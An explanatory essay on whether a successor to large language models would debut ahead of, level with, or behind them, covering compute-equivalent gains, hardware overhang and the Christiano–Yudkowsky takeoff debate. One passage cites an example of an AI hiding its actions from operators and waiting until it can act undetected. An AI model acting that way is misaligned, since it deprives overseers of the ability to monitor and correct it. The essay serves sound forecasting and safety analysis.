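# Would a new AI paradigm start ahead of or behind the one it replaces?

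## What does it mean for a new AI paradigm to start ahead or behind?

An AI paradigm is a family of AI methods that share a core way of learning. The best general-purpose AI systems of 2026 belong to one paradigm, the large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and act. LLMs gain much of their skill through imitation learning, or copying recorded human behaviour, in this case writing. Some researchers expect a different paradigm to replace LLMs. The new paradigm might start out weaker than LLMs and catch up over years, take over at about the level LLMs had reached, or be far ahead of them when it first appears.

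The incumbent is the paradigm that currently gives the best general results and receives most of the investment. A challenger is a different paradigm that might replace it.

The existing paradigm is still improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast gains in the skills that AI research requires. Their employer, the testing nonprofit METR, also found weak spots. Its staff judged that none of the AI tests designed by models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026 as they build AI infrastructure, nearly three times the 2024 level, as Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*.

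### How far back the branches part

Whether a method counts as new depends on what you compare it with. Scott Alexander illustrates this with a family tree of AI methods in his Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The dates and steps below are his.

| Date | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Programs made of simple connected units that learn from examples |
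| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | Several layers of units, each feeding the next |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Many layers, large datasets and fast chips |
| 2017 | Transformer, LLM | A network design that relates each word in a passage to the others |
| 2022 | Chatbots | Further training on people's ratings of the answers |
| 2024 | Chain of thought | Training and computing time for working through a problem before answering |

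Any two of today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor on this tree. An AI that used deep learning but no transformer would share with them only the ancestor from 2010. Alexander places the kind of AI that Yann LeCun hopes for roughly there. LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer, thinks the first AI with human breadth will use deep learning but will not be an LLM. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how he left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the world behaves, at a startup named AMI. Gary Marcus, another critic of LLMs, expects a mixture of deep learning and something else, which would put part of its ancestry on a separate branch.

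The earlier a new method split from LLMs, the less it can reuse from them. A method that split off in 2022 could keep most of their code, data and chips, and would probably start close to their level. One that split off in 2010 would have more to rebuild, and how efficiently it turns computing power into skill could also differ more from LLMs, for better or worse.

There is no sharp line between a new paradigm and an improved old one. The training that taught LLMs to reason step by step was a large change, but it started from networks that had already learned from text, so it counts here as an improvement to the old paradigm. Some future systems will be harder to classify. One reader who commented on *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, expected human-level AI to look like an LLM with extra parts. If so, the question of whether the new paradigm started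 ahead may have no clear answer.

### Measuring a lead in computing

Researchers measure training compute, the amount of computing used to train an AI, in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. According to another comment on Byrnes's essay, a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, and buying that much computing would cost roughly $200,000.

More training compute generally gives a more capable model, so other kinds of improvement can be measured by how much more compute would have had the same effect. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call this measure the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers train one model by the old method with compute C, and another with the same compute and the new technique. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method alone would have needed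 to reach the second model's better score. The gain is C′/C, so it is 5 if the old method would have needed five times as much compute.

Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for add-ons to existing models, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but it works for whole paradigms too. Researchers often multiply the gain by the compute actually spent and call the product effective compute, as a post in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI explains. This gives a simple test of who is ahead. Write G for the challenger's gain over the incumbent:

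challenger ahead if G × (challenger's compute) > (incumbent's compute)

A new paradigm can therefore have a much better algorithm and still start behind. If it uses compute 100 times more efficiently than the incumbent but has only a thousandth as much, it performs as well as the incumbent would with a tenth of its current compute.

### When does a paradigm start?

People use "start" to mean at least three different moments. The first is the idea, when someone has a method that works on a toy problem. The second is the debut, when someone first seriously tests the new method on tasks people use the incumbent for. The third is adoption, when the main developers move their money to it. These moments can be years apart. Alexander counts five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, its first commercial success, and attributes most of that time to scaling up.

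A challenger can be behind at the first idea, level at its debut and ahead at adoption, even if its algorithm never changes. As an example with invented figures, suppose that its compute-equivalent gain is always 100, and that the incumbent's best model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train and stays the same.

| Moment | Challenger's training compute | Compute the incumbent needs to match it | Challenger's position |
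|---|---|---|---|
| First idea | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Far behind |
| Debut | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Level |
| Adoption | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP | Ahead by a factor of 100 |

Only the budget moved. Two people could disagree about whether this challenger "started ahead" while agreeing on every number in the table.

A constant gain is a simplification. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design for language. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times to reach a better level. An improvement whose gain changes with the amount of compute is called scale-dependent, and it may even be a handicap in small experiments. In that case, the crossover point is the amount of compute above which the challenger beats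 the incumbent, and a challenger that debuts below that point will look worse than it is.

### Three curves, and several yardsticks

A plot of performance against time can show three distinct curves: the incumbent's best result, the challenger's best result, and the frontier, which is the best performance available from any paradigm at each date. If there are only two paradigms, the frontier is the higher of the other two curves.

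A new paradigm can go from useless to nearly as capable as the best existing systems within months without advancing the frontier. Anyone who tracks only the best available system would see smooth progress, then perhaps a change in pace when the new paradigm overtakes the old one. I suspect this explains a good part of the disagreement over "sudden" progress, since people who expect AI to advance smoothly may be talking about the frontier, while people who expect a new kind of AI to arrive abruptly may be talking about the new paradigm. Both can be right about the same events. A new paradigm that starts behind can still be cause for concern, because once it takes the lead, the frontier advances at its rate, which may be much faster than the old one.

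All three curves depend on what the vertical axis measures. For example, OpenAI made InstructGPT by training a language model further to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this extra training had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 on tests of following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and none on many more. A method can also be ahead on score but behind on cost. By their estimates, having a second model pick the best of 100 attempted solutions was worth more than 26 times the training compute on a mathematics test, but each answer cost 200 times as much to produce.

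A new paradigm could also lead in sample efficiency, needing little data or experience to reach a given skill, while its best scores stayed below those of LLMs trained on far more text. A system with good research judgment but mediocre coding would beat LLMs on some of METR's tasks and lose on others, and whether that counts as a lead depends on which tasks people care about.

The problem also arises with older technologies, such as nuclear weapons. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and found that nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years' worth of earlier progress in energy released per weight of explosive. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports no clear progress in energy released per dollar, though on weak evidence.

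### Overtaking, handover and leapfrog

AI Impacts calls a sudden jump in a performance trend a discontinuity, and measures it by how many years early the new result came, compared with the earlier rate of progress. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years' worth of progress, in five years, which makes the discontinuity 95 years.

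With this unit the possible outcomes are easy to state:

- **Gradual overtaking.** The challenger debuts below the incumbent, improves faster and eventually passes it.
- **Handover at the same level.** Developers switch when the two are about equal. Alexander forecasts something close to this, with scaling resuming from wherever LLMs left off.
- **Leapfrog.** The debut itself puts the challenger ahead of the incumbent by several years of progress at the earlier rate. Byrnes expects an extreme version, in which a far more efficient kind of AI emerges suddenly.

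Turning a compute-equivalent gain into years takes one more number, the yearly growth of the incumbent's effective compute. A researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter offers a personal best guess: better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. Multiplied together, that is roughly 41-fold, and the lead in years is

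log(lead in effective compute) / log(41)

A hundredfold lead is then worth about 15 months, and a thousandfold lead a little under two years. Even a millionfold lead is worth less than four years, or about six and a half if software progress is at the bottom of that researcher's range. These figures are rough because the two growth rates come from different data and the same researcher describes the evidence on software progress as shoddy. But the faster the incumbent improves, the sooner it erases any given advantage in efficiency. A challenger with a hundredfold gain would lose its whole lead before its debut if it spent 15 months in development on a budget that did not grow.

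The size of the budget depends partly on existing hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses that term for a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody develops the software. The LessWrong entry *Computing Overhang* describes the same situation in terms of a new algorithm that uses existing machines far more efficiently than the old ones did. In both cases the available computing far exceeds what the new algorithm needs. The surplus could go into a larger training run, which raises the challenger's level, or into running many copies at once, without waiting for new chip factories. The data centres that LLM developers are paying for now could therefore help the paradigm that replaces LLMs, provided it runs on the same chips.

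A challenger might also save time by learning from the incumbent through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This could quickly bring the challenger close to the level of LLMs, making a handover more likely than a long period of catching up.

### Why the starting point matters

The stakes are highest if the paradigm changes when AI is near human ability. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of it. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It may be gradual or sudden, and it can be fast without a discontinuity if progress keeps accelerating along a single trend.

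If a new paradigm starts behind, people can study weak versions first. Researchers can find out how it fails, developers can try safeguards on systems that could do little damage, and governments can see roughly what is coming. A paradigm that starts ahead removes most of this time to prepare. Byrnes expects the new systems to need so little compute that tens of thousands of groups could train them, in which case rules that rely on monitoring a few giant data centres would be of little use.

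A new paradigm could also start at the same level as the one it replaces. There would be no sudden jump in ability, but systems with equal scores may behave differently, and tests and safeguards designed for LLMs might work poorly on a system that learns in a different way. Developers would have much less experience of how the new AI goes wrong, even though it would be as capable as the old one.

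## Why would a new method be adopted only once it beats the old one?

Companies rarely replace a working technology with something worse. If the rivals to LLMs improve in small steps, the first one good enough to adopt should be only slightly better than the LLMs it replaces. This is the main argument for expecting a new paradigm to take over at about the level of the old one:

1. AI companies and their customers switch to a new method only if they gain by switching.
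2. Engineers have spent years improving the incumbent, so a newcomer has to beat a high standard.
3. A slightly worse version of anything is easier to build than a better one, so it arrives first.
4. Companies will therefore switch near the point where the two performance curves cross, and the frontier will not jump.

In the best-known version of this argument, *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. He forecast that world economic output would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Output currently takes about 25 years to double, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), so Christiano expects a period of very fast growth before growth becomes extreme. His shorter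 summary, *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), reduces the case to two claims, that a cruder version is easier to build and that it would have almost as large an effect. He thinks history supports this well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano was writing about AI overtaking human work, but the same reasoning applies when one kind of AI overtakes another. He made the connection himself in September 2021, when he debated the essay in an online chat with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks it is badly wrong. Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2008 that AI could become superhuman very quickly. Christiano conceded that a new competitor that improves faster can produce a giant win. He said the size of the win depends on whether people adopt the competitor when it is already far ahead of its predecessor or when it is still slightly worse, and he expected the latter.

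### Two curves that cross

Suppose the old method scores 100 on some test and gains 10 points a year, while the new one scores 40 and gains 40 points a year. The new method starts 60 points behind and closes 30 of them each year, so the two meet after two years, at 120.

| Year | Incumbent | Challenger | Frontier, if people test the challenger from the start | Frontier, if the first test is in year 3 |
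|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 80 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2.5 | 125 | 140 | 140 | 125 |
| 3 | 130 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

If researchers test the challenger from the start, they see it catching up and switch at about year two. The frontier, then at 120 points, does not jump, but its growth speeds up from 10 points a year to 40. Christiano expects a similar shift to faster growth when the output of AI overtakes that of people.

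Now suppose nobody tests the challenger seriously until year three. It debuts at 160, when the incumbent is at 130. The incumbent would not have reached 160 until year six, so the frontier jumps by three years of progress.

The jump depends on how late the first test is and how much faster the challenger improves. Let r be the challenger's yearly gain divided by the incumbent's, and d the number of years between the crossing and the first test. Measured in years of progress at the old rate,

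jump = d × (r − 1)

In the example r is 4, so each year of delay adds three years to the jump. A year's delay would add one year if the challenger improved twice as fast as the incumbent, and ten years if it improved eleven times as fast.

Someone who recorded only the frontier, once a year, would write down 100, 110, 120 and 160 in both cases. Early tests also show the challenger's own scores, 40 and then 80, while there is still time to react. So even if the challenger improves smoothly, the change is gradual only if somebody tests it early and lets other people see the results. If one company tested it in secret for three years, everyone else would still be surprised by a debut at 160.

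Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had recently released. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a high level, because the next-best coding assistant was useless. He specified that he was comparing it with assistants already released to the public, not with the series of earlier prototypes that people inside OpenAI had seen and the public had not. Christiano thought Codex itself was still close to useless and would become valuable by small steps.

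The late debut in the example also assumes that the challenger kept improving for three years without a serious test. That could happen inside a secretive company, or among researchers who worked only on small problems. If everyone had stopped working on it, it would still have been at 40.

### Would anyone notice a weaker version?

Christiano argues that when a technology is obviously valuable, there is money in improving it, so many people look for improvements and soon find the easy ones. Yudkowsky suggested during the debate that an AI system might start working only once somebody told its builders about a missing trick, such as batch normalisation, which makes deep networks easier to train. Christiano replied that this happens all the time to individual projects, but not to the best ones in the field, whose engineers have already made the easy improvements.

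Christiano explained the exceptions by a lack of investment. When he, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued their discussion on 20 September 2021, he said large gains were possible in the board game Go because people had invested so little in it. Individual programmers had written the previous best Go programs, while AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, was built by DeepMind, a large laboratory. Even so, Christiano estimated that the jump was equal to only a few years of progress.

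By this reasoning, a sudden, large increase in spending makes jumps more likely. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Spending is growing fast today, but far less than that. Heavy spending on LLMs makes it hard for a small team to find a large, cheap improvement to them. It is much weaker evidence that anyone has explored the alternatives thoroughly, because even when many people work on AI, only a dozen may be working on the method that eventually replaces LLMs.

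Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, restated the argument in 2025 in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, where Byrnes answers the claim that if a much more powerful paradigm existed, somebody would already have found it. Greenblatt thinks a related claim is stronger, that whoever finds the new paradigm will at first have an incomplete and inefficient version. Developers might use this version together with LLMs, and its early gains would then appear as part of the existing trend. The trend could still bend sharply, but the new paradigm would pass through a range of useful but limited versions on the way. Greenblatt also expects the first capable versions to need very large computer clusters, so the biggest developers would have them well before anyone could train one on a home computer.

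Byrnes agrees that brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well. But he thinks a weak version would impress people only if it did something LLMs cannot, and he expects it to reach that point when it is nearly finished. Until then, it would be worse than LLMs at things they already do well. If he is right, the high standard set by LLMs makes a rival harder to build, but it also makes the rival seem pointless for more of its development, with fewer people watching.

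Another commenter thought that evolution gives a reason to expect useful intermediate versions. Evolution works by small changes to what already exists, so the brain's way of learning must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. The commenter allowed, though, that one innovation might account for most of the value. A critic replied by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the last piece is in place. AI researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position.

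### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of the impact. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, but language, mathematics and spaceships came after the second.

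The change was also quick, taking about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when many animal groups first appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about one year. Alexander calls the comparison forced, since there is no reason for the two histories to run at the same relative speed. But if a new paradigm did develop like this, its early versions would be like the chimpanzees, close to the final design but of almost no practical use, so companies would have little reason to adopt them.

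Christiano considers the jump from chimpanzees to humans the best argument against his view, but still a weak one. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that left more offspring, not those that were better at science or building machines. A few small changes might have made them much better at technology, but would not have spread if they barely helped the individuals that had them. Much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups, whereas selection acts mainly on individuals. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early, while the rest of the system is still crude. Alexander compares the chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. Its sales would soar as soon as it hired one, but few companies that care about profit would go without one for long.

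Yudkowsky replied that what evolution was selecting for hardly matters. A fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain produced ability in a huge range of new fields at once, so such designs exist and AI researchers could come across one. In his view, Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently, and then treated smooth progress as the default.

The researcher Carl Shulman doubts there was any such design change. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject later in 2021, he told them that human brains are not strong evidence of a fundamental innovation in software. Larger brains and gradual selection for communication and culture could explain the difference. If so, the human case looks more like scaling up an old paradigm than inventing a new one.

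Alexander became convinced that the analogy deserves little weight. Christiano's reply does weaken it, but works better for improvements to LLMs than for a change of paradigm. A company that rewards usefulness will fund small changes that improve its current models. A rival method that scores 40 when LLMs score 100 is not useful yet, and a company that judges research by this year's results may neglect it for the same reason that natural selection never produced scientific chimpanzees. Developers, unlike natural selection, can look ahead, so how far the reply weakens the analogy depends largely on how often they fund a method for its potential.

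Usefulness can also rise steeply even when people are deliberately trying to increase it. If each generation passes a skill on correctly 90% of the time, the skill will last ten generations on average. At 95% it will last 20, and at 99% it will last 100. The same calculation applies to an AI agent that has to get every step of a long task right. With a 1% chance of error at each step, it makes its first mistake after 100 steps on average, and with a 0.1% chance, after 1,000. A new paradigm that made somewhat fewer errors than LLMs could therefore finish much longer tasks.

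### What a smooth curve can hide

A performance curve can stay smooth even when the technology behind it changes completely. In a graph of British economic output that Alexander reproduces, the Industrial Revolution is part of a smooth exponential curve. Nobody could tell from the curve that steam engines had taken over work once done by muscle and water.

An AI company's revenue might not reveal a change of paradigm either. If the company replaced the LLM behind its chatbot with a new kind of model of the same quality, subscribers would keep paying and benchmark scores would hardly change. Someone could correctly forecast revenue or benchmark scores every year and still miss the switch.

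The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, explaining Christiano's view to Yudkowsky, said he expects smooth progress only on measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Not many people around 1903 were trying hard to increase the height a flying machine could reach, so the Wright brothers could break sharply with past heights without immediately affecting the travel industry. A challenger could likewise break sharply with LLMs on a measure that few developers were trying to improve.

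A small change in ability can also produce a large change in results. Yudkowsky gives the example of a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 further atoms to split, but grows without outside help if the average is 1.001. He thinks AI that improves itself could have a similar threshold. In another of his examples, an AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait and do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide all of them might act at once. Its ability to hide might have improved gradually, but people watching its behaviour would see a large, sudden change.

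It may also be unclear beforehand which measure to watch. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, the only sign is a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. People work out the right scale and see that progress had been steady only afterwards, too late to have foreseen the change.

### How large could the first lead be?

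If people adopt a new method only once it is better than the old one, it will be ahead when they adopt it, but the lead could be small or large. Similarly, someone who changes jobs only for higher pay will get a rise with every move, but the rise could be 2% or 200%.

To put a limit on the lead, we also need to know how often people test the challenger and how much a single discovery can improve it. Suppose they test it every T years, and that the largest sudden advance between two tests adds J points. Then, the first time the challenger wins,

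lead ≤ (difference in yearly gains) × T + J

In the example above, the new method gains 30 more points a year than the incumbent. With a test every three months and no sudden advances, its lead could be at most 7.5 points, or nine months of the incumbent's progress. But a single discovery worth 60 points would raise the limit to 67.5 points, nearly seven years of the incumbent's progress, and more frequent testing could not bring that limit below 60.

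Adoption can also lag behind test results. A company that switches paradigms may have to rewrite code, retrain staff and rebuild its safety checks. If the company found this worthwhile only for a 30-point lead, it would wait until year three to switch, even if it tested the new paradigm every week. Its customers would then see a jump from 130 to 160, although anyone following the test results would have expected it.

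Shulman and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who took part in the later discussion with Cotra and Christiano, disagreed about how much the history of other technologies counts as evidence about AI. Bensinger argued that ships and bridges would have improved at the same pace whether or not there is an algorithm within reach that does science as well as people do without enormous amounts of computing. He therefore did not see how their history could count for much. Shulman answered that the record covers a vast number of ideas, including past ideas in computer science, and shows that progress is usually spread over many small contributions. He said a huge leap in performance with no cruder predecessors would be a "separate, additional miracle" that happened to coincide with AI's takeoff.

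Shulman's point is a good reason to think a very large J is unlikely, but it cannot rule one out. Bensinger is right that evidence about AI itself, where there is any, should count for more. Christiano is not certain either. According to Alexander, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### If LLMs stop improving

Alexander's May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten gives a different reason to expect a new paradigm to start at the level the old one reached. As long as extra computing keeps making LLMs better, he argues, the leading companies do not need a new paradigm and will not risk pursuing one. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have. Once one works, progress will resume from where it stopped, at about the same rate. He bases this on past paradigms, which were useful because they let scaling continue after an older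 method had stopped turning extra computing into better results efficiently.

But if companies behave this way, they will usually test challengers late. Suppose the incumbent in the earlier example stalls at 120 in year two and the companies start looking for alternatives in year three. If small research groups have kept improving the challenger, it will already be at 160, which is 40 points above the LLMs. If nobody has worked on it and it is still at 40, gaining 40 points a year once it has funding, the frontier will stay at 120 for another two years. Alexander's smooth handover requires a challenger that happens to be near 120 when the companies need it. The companies would pick the best of several proposals, which makes a long delay less likely and a lead more likely.

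Some companies may look for a new method while LLMs are still improving, as LeCun's startup AMI is already doing. Academic groups can also try new methods whether or not the leading companies are interested. Most of these groups have far less computing power, so their results may show only how a method performs at small scale.

Alexander notes that a leading company willing to bet on a new method that had been shelved could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Within months, the method would receive an increase in computing power that LLMs received over years, and it could go from well below their level to well above it between one test and the next.

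## How could a better algorithm leapfrog on hardware that already exists?

A company can give a new method a sudden, enormous increase in computing power only if the chips already exist. If the only thing missing is an idea, they probably will. The argument has four steps:

1. To build an AI of a given ability, developers need a suitable algorithm and enough computing power to run it.
2. The world's stock of computing power grows every year, whether or not anyone has found the algorithm.
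3. If the algorithm comes first, developers build the AI as soon as they can barely afford the hardware. They have nothing to spare, so it then improves only as fast as they can get more or better chips.
4. If the hardware comes first, the stock keeps growing past what the algorithm needs, and whoever finds the algorithm can use the surplus immediately.

The size of the surplus depends on how late the algorithm is. If computing power doubles every D years, and the algorithm arrives L years after there was enough hardware for it,

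computing power available ÷ computing power needed = 2^(L/D)

If available computing power doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, an algorithm discovered ten years after hardware could first run it would have 32 times the computing power it needs. AI data centres are growing much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a three-year delay would give the algorithm 35 times what it needs.

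### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) developed the argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, responding to a popular forecast by several futurists that computers as powerful as a human brain would become cheap within decades and that human-level AI would follow soon afterwards. Anders Sandberg's summary of the conference talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives example dates of 2040 for the cheap computers and 2070 for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

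Shulman and Sandberg doubted that good hardware would lead so directly to good software. Faster computers had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought bigger improvements. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without comparable progress in AI. They suspected research had to happen in sequence, because scientists must see the results of one experiment before they can design the next. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably could not match 1,000 working for ten.

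They concluded that people who think the software is easy to develop should expect human-level AI early. Its builders would barely be able to afford the hardware, so progress would at first follow Moore's law at about the same pace. People who think the software is hard to develop should expect human-level AI late, with a large surplus of hardware and a sudden takeoff. Sandberg found it difficult to make a coherent case for AI that arrives late and develops smoothly.

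Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also pointed out that an AI that arrives late might think much faster than humans from the start. Biological minds run at a fixed speed, but people can move software to faster machines.

The evidence from 2010 is out of date. LLM developers have since spent years turning extra computing power into extra ability, so the link between the two is stronger than it looked then. But Shulman and Sandberg's two cases could now both be true, with LLMs limited by hardware and a challenger by software.

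The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought such arguments to a wider audience, along with a simple formula for the speed of takeoff:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance for a while, because developers can rent more chips.

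### Byrnes's estimate

Byrnes proposes a much more extreme version in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the next paradigm to learn as the human brain does. He guesses that running an AI with human-level ability at human speed will take about one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home gaming computer. He thinks the same hardware would be enough to train the AI from scratch.

He expects the new AI to need 1,000 times less training compute than LLMs used in 2022. He uses GPT-4 for comparison, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his estimate comes to 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is about a fifteenth of the 3 × 10²³ FLOP that one of his commenters gave for a human lifetime. He bases his estimate on his own views about which computations the brain performs, and he does not defend it in the essay.

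Byrnes thinks the new paradigm could go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in zero to two years, with at most about 30 person-years of research. At the low end, a single training run would take it from one to the other, perhaps within a week.

Byrnes does not think AI would have to improve itself for this to happen. Imitation learning gives LLMs human-level skills quickly, but it is unclear how to take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding. Once it could do that, he argues, more training could take it past the human level with very little extra research. Developers could also give it more neurons, run it faster, or make copies that share what they learn. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that takeoff would be fast even if nobody put more effort into research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario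 based on LLMs, improving AI is hard and gets harder, but takeoff is still fast because research effort grows even faster.

The new superintelligence would still have gaps in its knowledge. Byrnes imagines that it might know nothing about cryptocurrency, for example, but could become better than any human expert after a day of study. He also doubts that anyone would sell early versions. Training would be so cheap that the developers would not need customers to pay for more chips, and their engineers would have better things to do than prepare a weak model for release. If so, the public might not see the AI until it was already far ahead.

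Byrnes roughly guesses that the paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years. In early 2026 he told Liron, host of the show *Doom Debates*, that he still expected it. He no longer says that LLMs will "plateau", because they can keep improving in some ways without ever matching the brain in others. He also said that LLMs' current abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to predict them.

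### Could training be that fast?

Byrnes expects researchers to finish a training run in a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in AI training. Ten of them would need 23 days at full speed to do 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about two months at 40% of full speed, which is more realistic for a large training run. Either is longer than Byrnes expects, but not by much for such a rough guess.

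It is less clear that an AI could do a childhood's worth of learning in two weeks. Byrnes assumes that it would learn more than 100 times as fast as a person, partly by running faster and partly by having many experiences in parallel. At 100 times human speed, 20 years of learning would take about ten weeks, so finishing in two would require about 500 times human speed.

Extra chips help only if the learning can happen in parallel. If each lesson depends on the one before, a developer with a million chips may finish no sooner than one with ten. At ten times human speed, a 20-year education would take two years, so one training run would take all the time Byrnes allows for takeoff. He replies that nobody would start a year-long run if they could spend a few months making the algorithm faster and then finish much sooner. That is sensible if such a speedup is possible.

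Training can be fast in some fields. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best in 25 hours of training. Greenblatt, who cites this in his comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, warns that measuring progress within a single training run can make it look misleadingly fast. Go is also unusually well suited to fast training, because a program can play against itself as often as its chips allow. Someone learning to run a company may have to wait months to find out whether a decision was right. More chips would let an AI read and think faster, but they would not make customers respond or cells grow sooner.

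### How many training runs would fit?

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some newer models have probably used 10²⁷ or more, but their developers rarely publish figures. If Byrnes is right about the new paradigm, the computers that trained Grok 4 could have trained 25,000 brain-like AIs in the same time. Those that trained GPT-4 could have trained 1,000, so the possible surplus grew 25-fold between the two models.

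Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which then had the computing power of about 370,000 H100s, could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. That is equivalent to 23,000 runs of the size Byrnes expects, or one every two minutes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in November 2026. Epoch AI projected that it would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, about three times as much as Fairwater.

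Greenblatt expects the first capable versions to need large clusters, and thinks researchers might start with an algorithm 1,000 times less efficient than the brain and take a while to match the brain's efficiency. If the brain uses 3 × 10²³ FLOP over a human lifetime, that first version would use 3 × 10²⁶.

| Efficiency of the new algorithm | FLOP per training run | Runs a month, Fairwater Atlanta (late 2025) | Runs a month, Colossus 2 (2026) |
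|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate | 2 × 10²² | 23,000 | 68,000 |
| Equal to the brain | 3 × 10²³ | 1,500 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 times worse than the brain | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 |

The last row shows almost no overhang. A single training run would need more than half the compute used to train Grok 4, so only a few companies could afford it, and they would have little left for anything larger. The overhang would appear gradually as researchers made the algorithm more efficient. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is one researcher's best guess for LLMs, the new paradigm would take three years to match the brain and more than four to reach Byrnes's figure.

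Byrnes expects most of this improvement to happen early, while the method still seems irrelevant. He argues that a slow takeoff requires a bottleneck that lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. Greenblatt answers that the algorithm's poor efficiency would be the bottleneck. So they disagree largely about when the efficiency gains come. If researchers find them on small computers before the method can do anything useful, the method debuts with an enormous overhang. But if a developer with a large cluster can make an inefficient version useful, much of the surplus goes into making that version work at all.

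### What could developers do with the surplus?

Developers could train a larger model, run more copies, run each copy faster, or do more experiments. All four would compete for the same chips.

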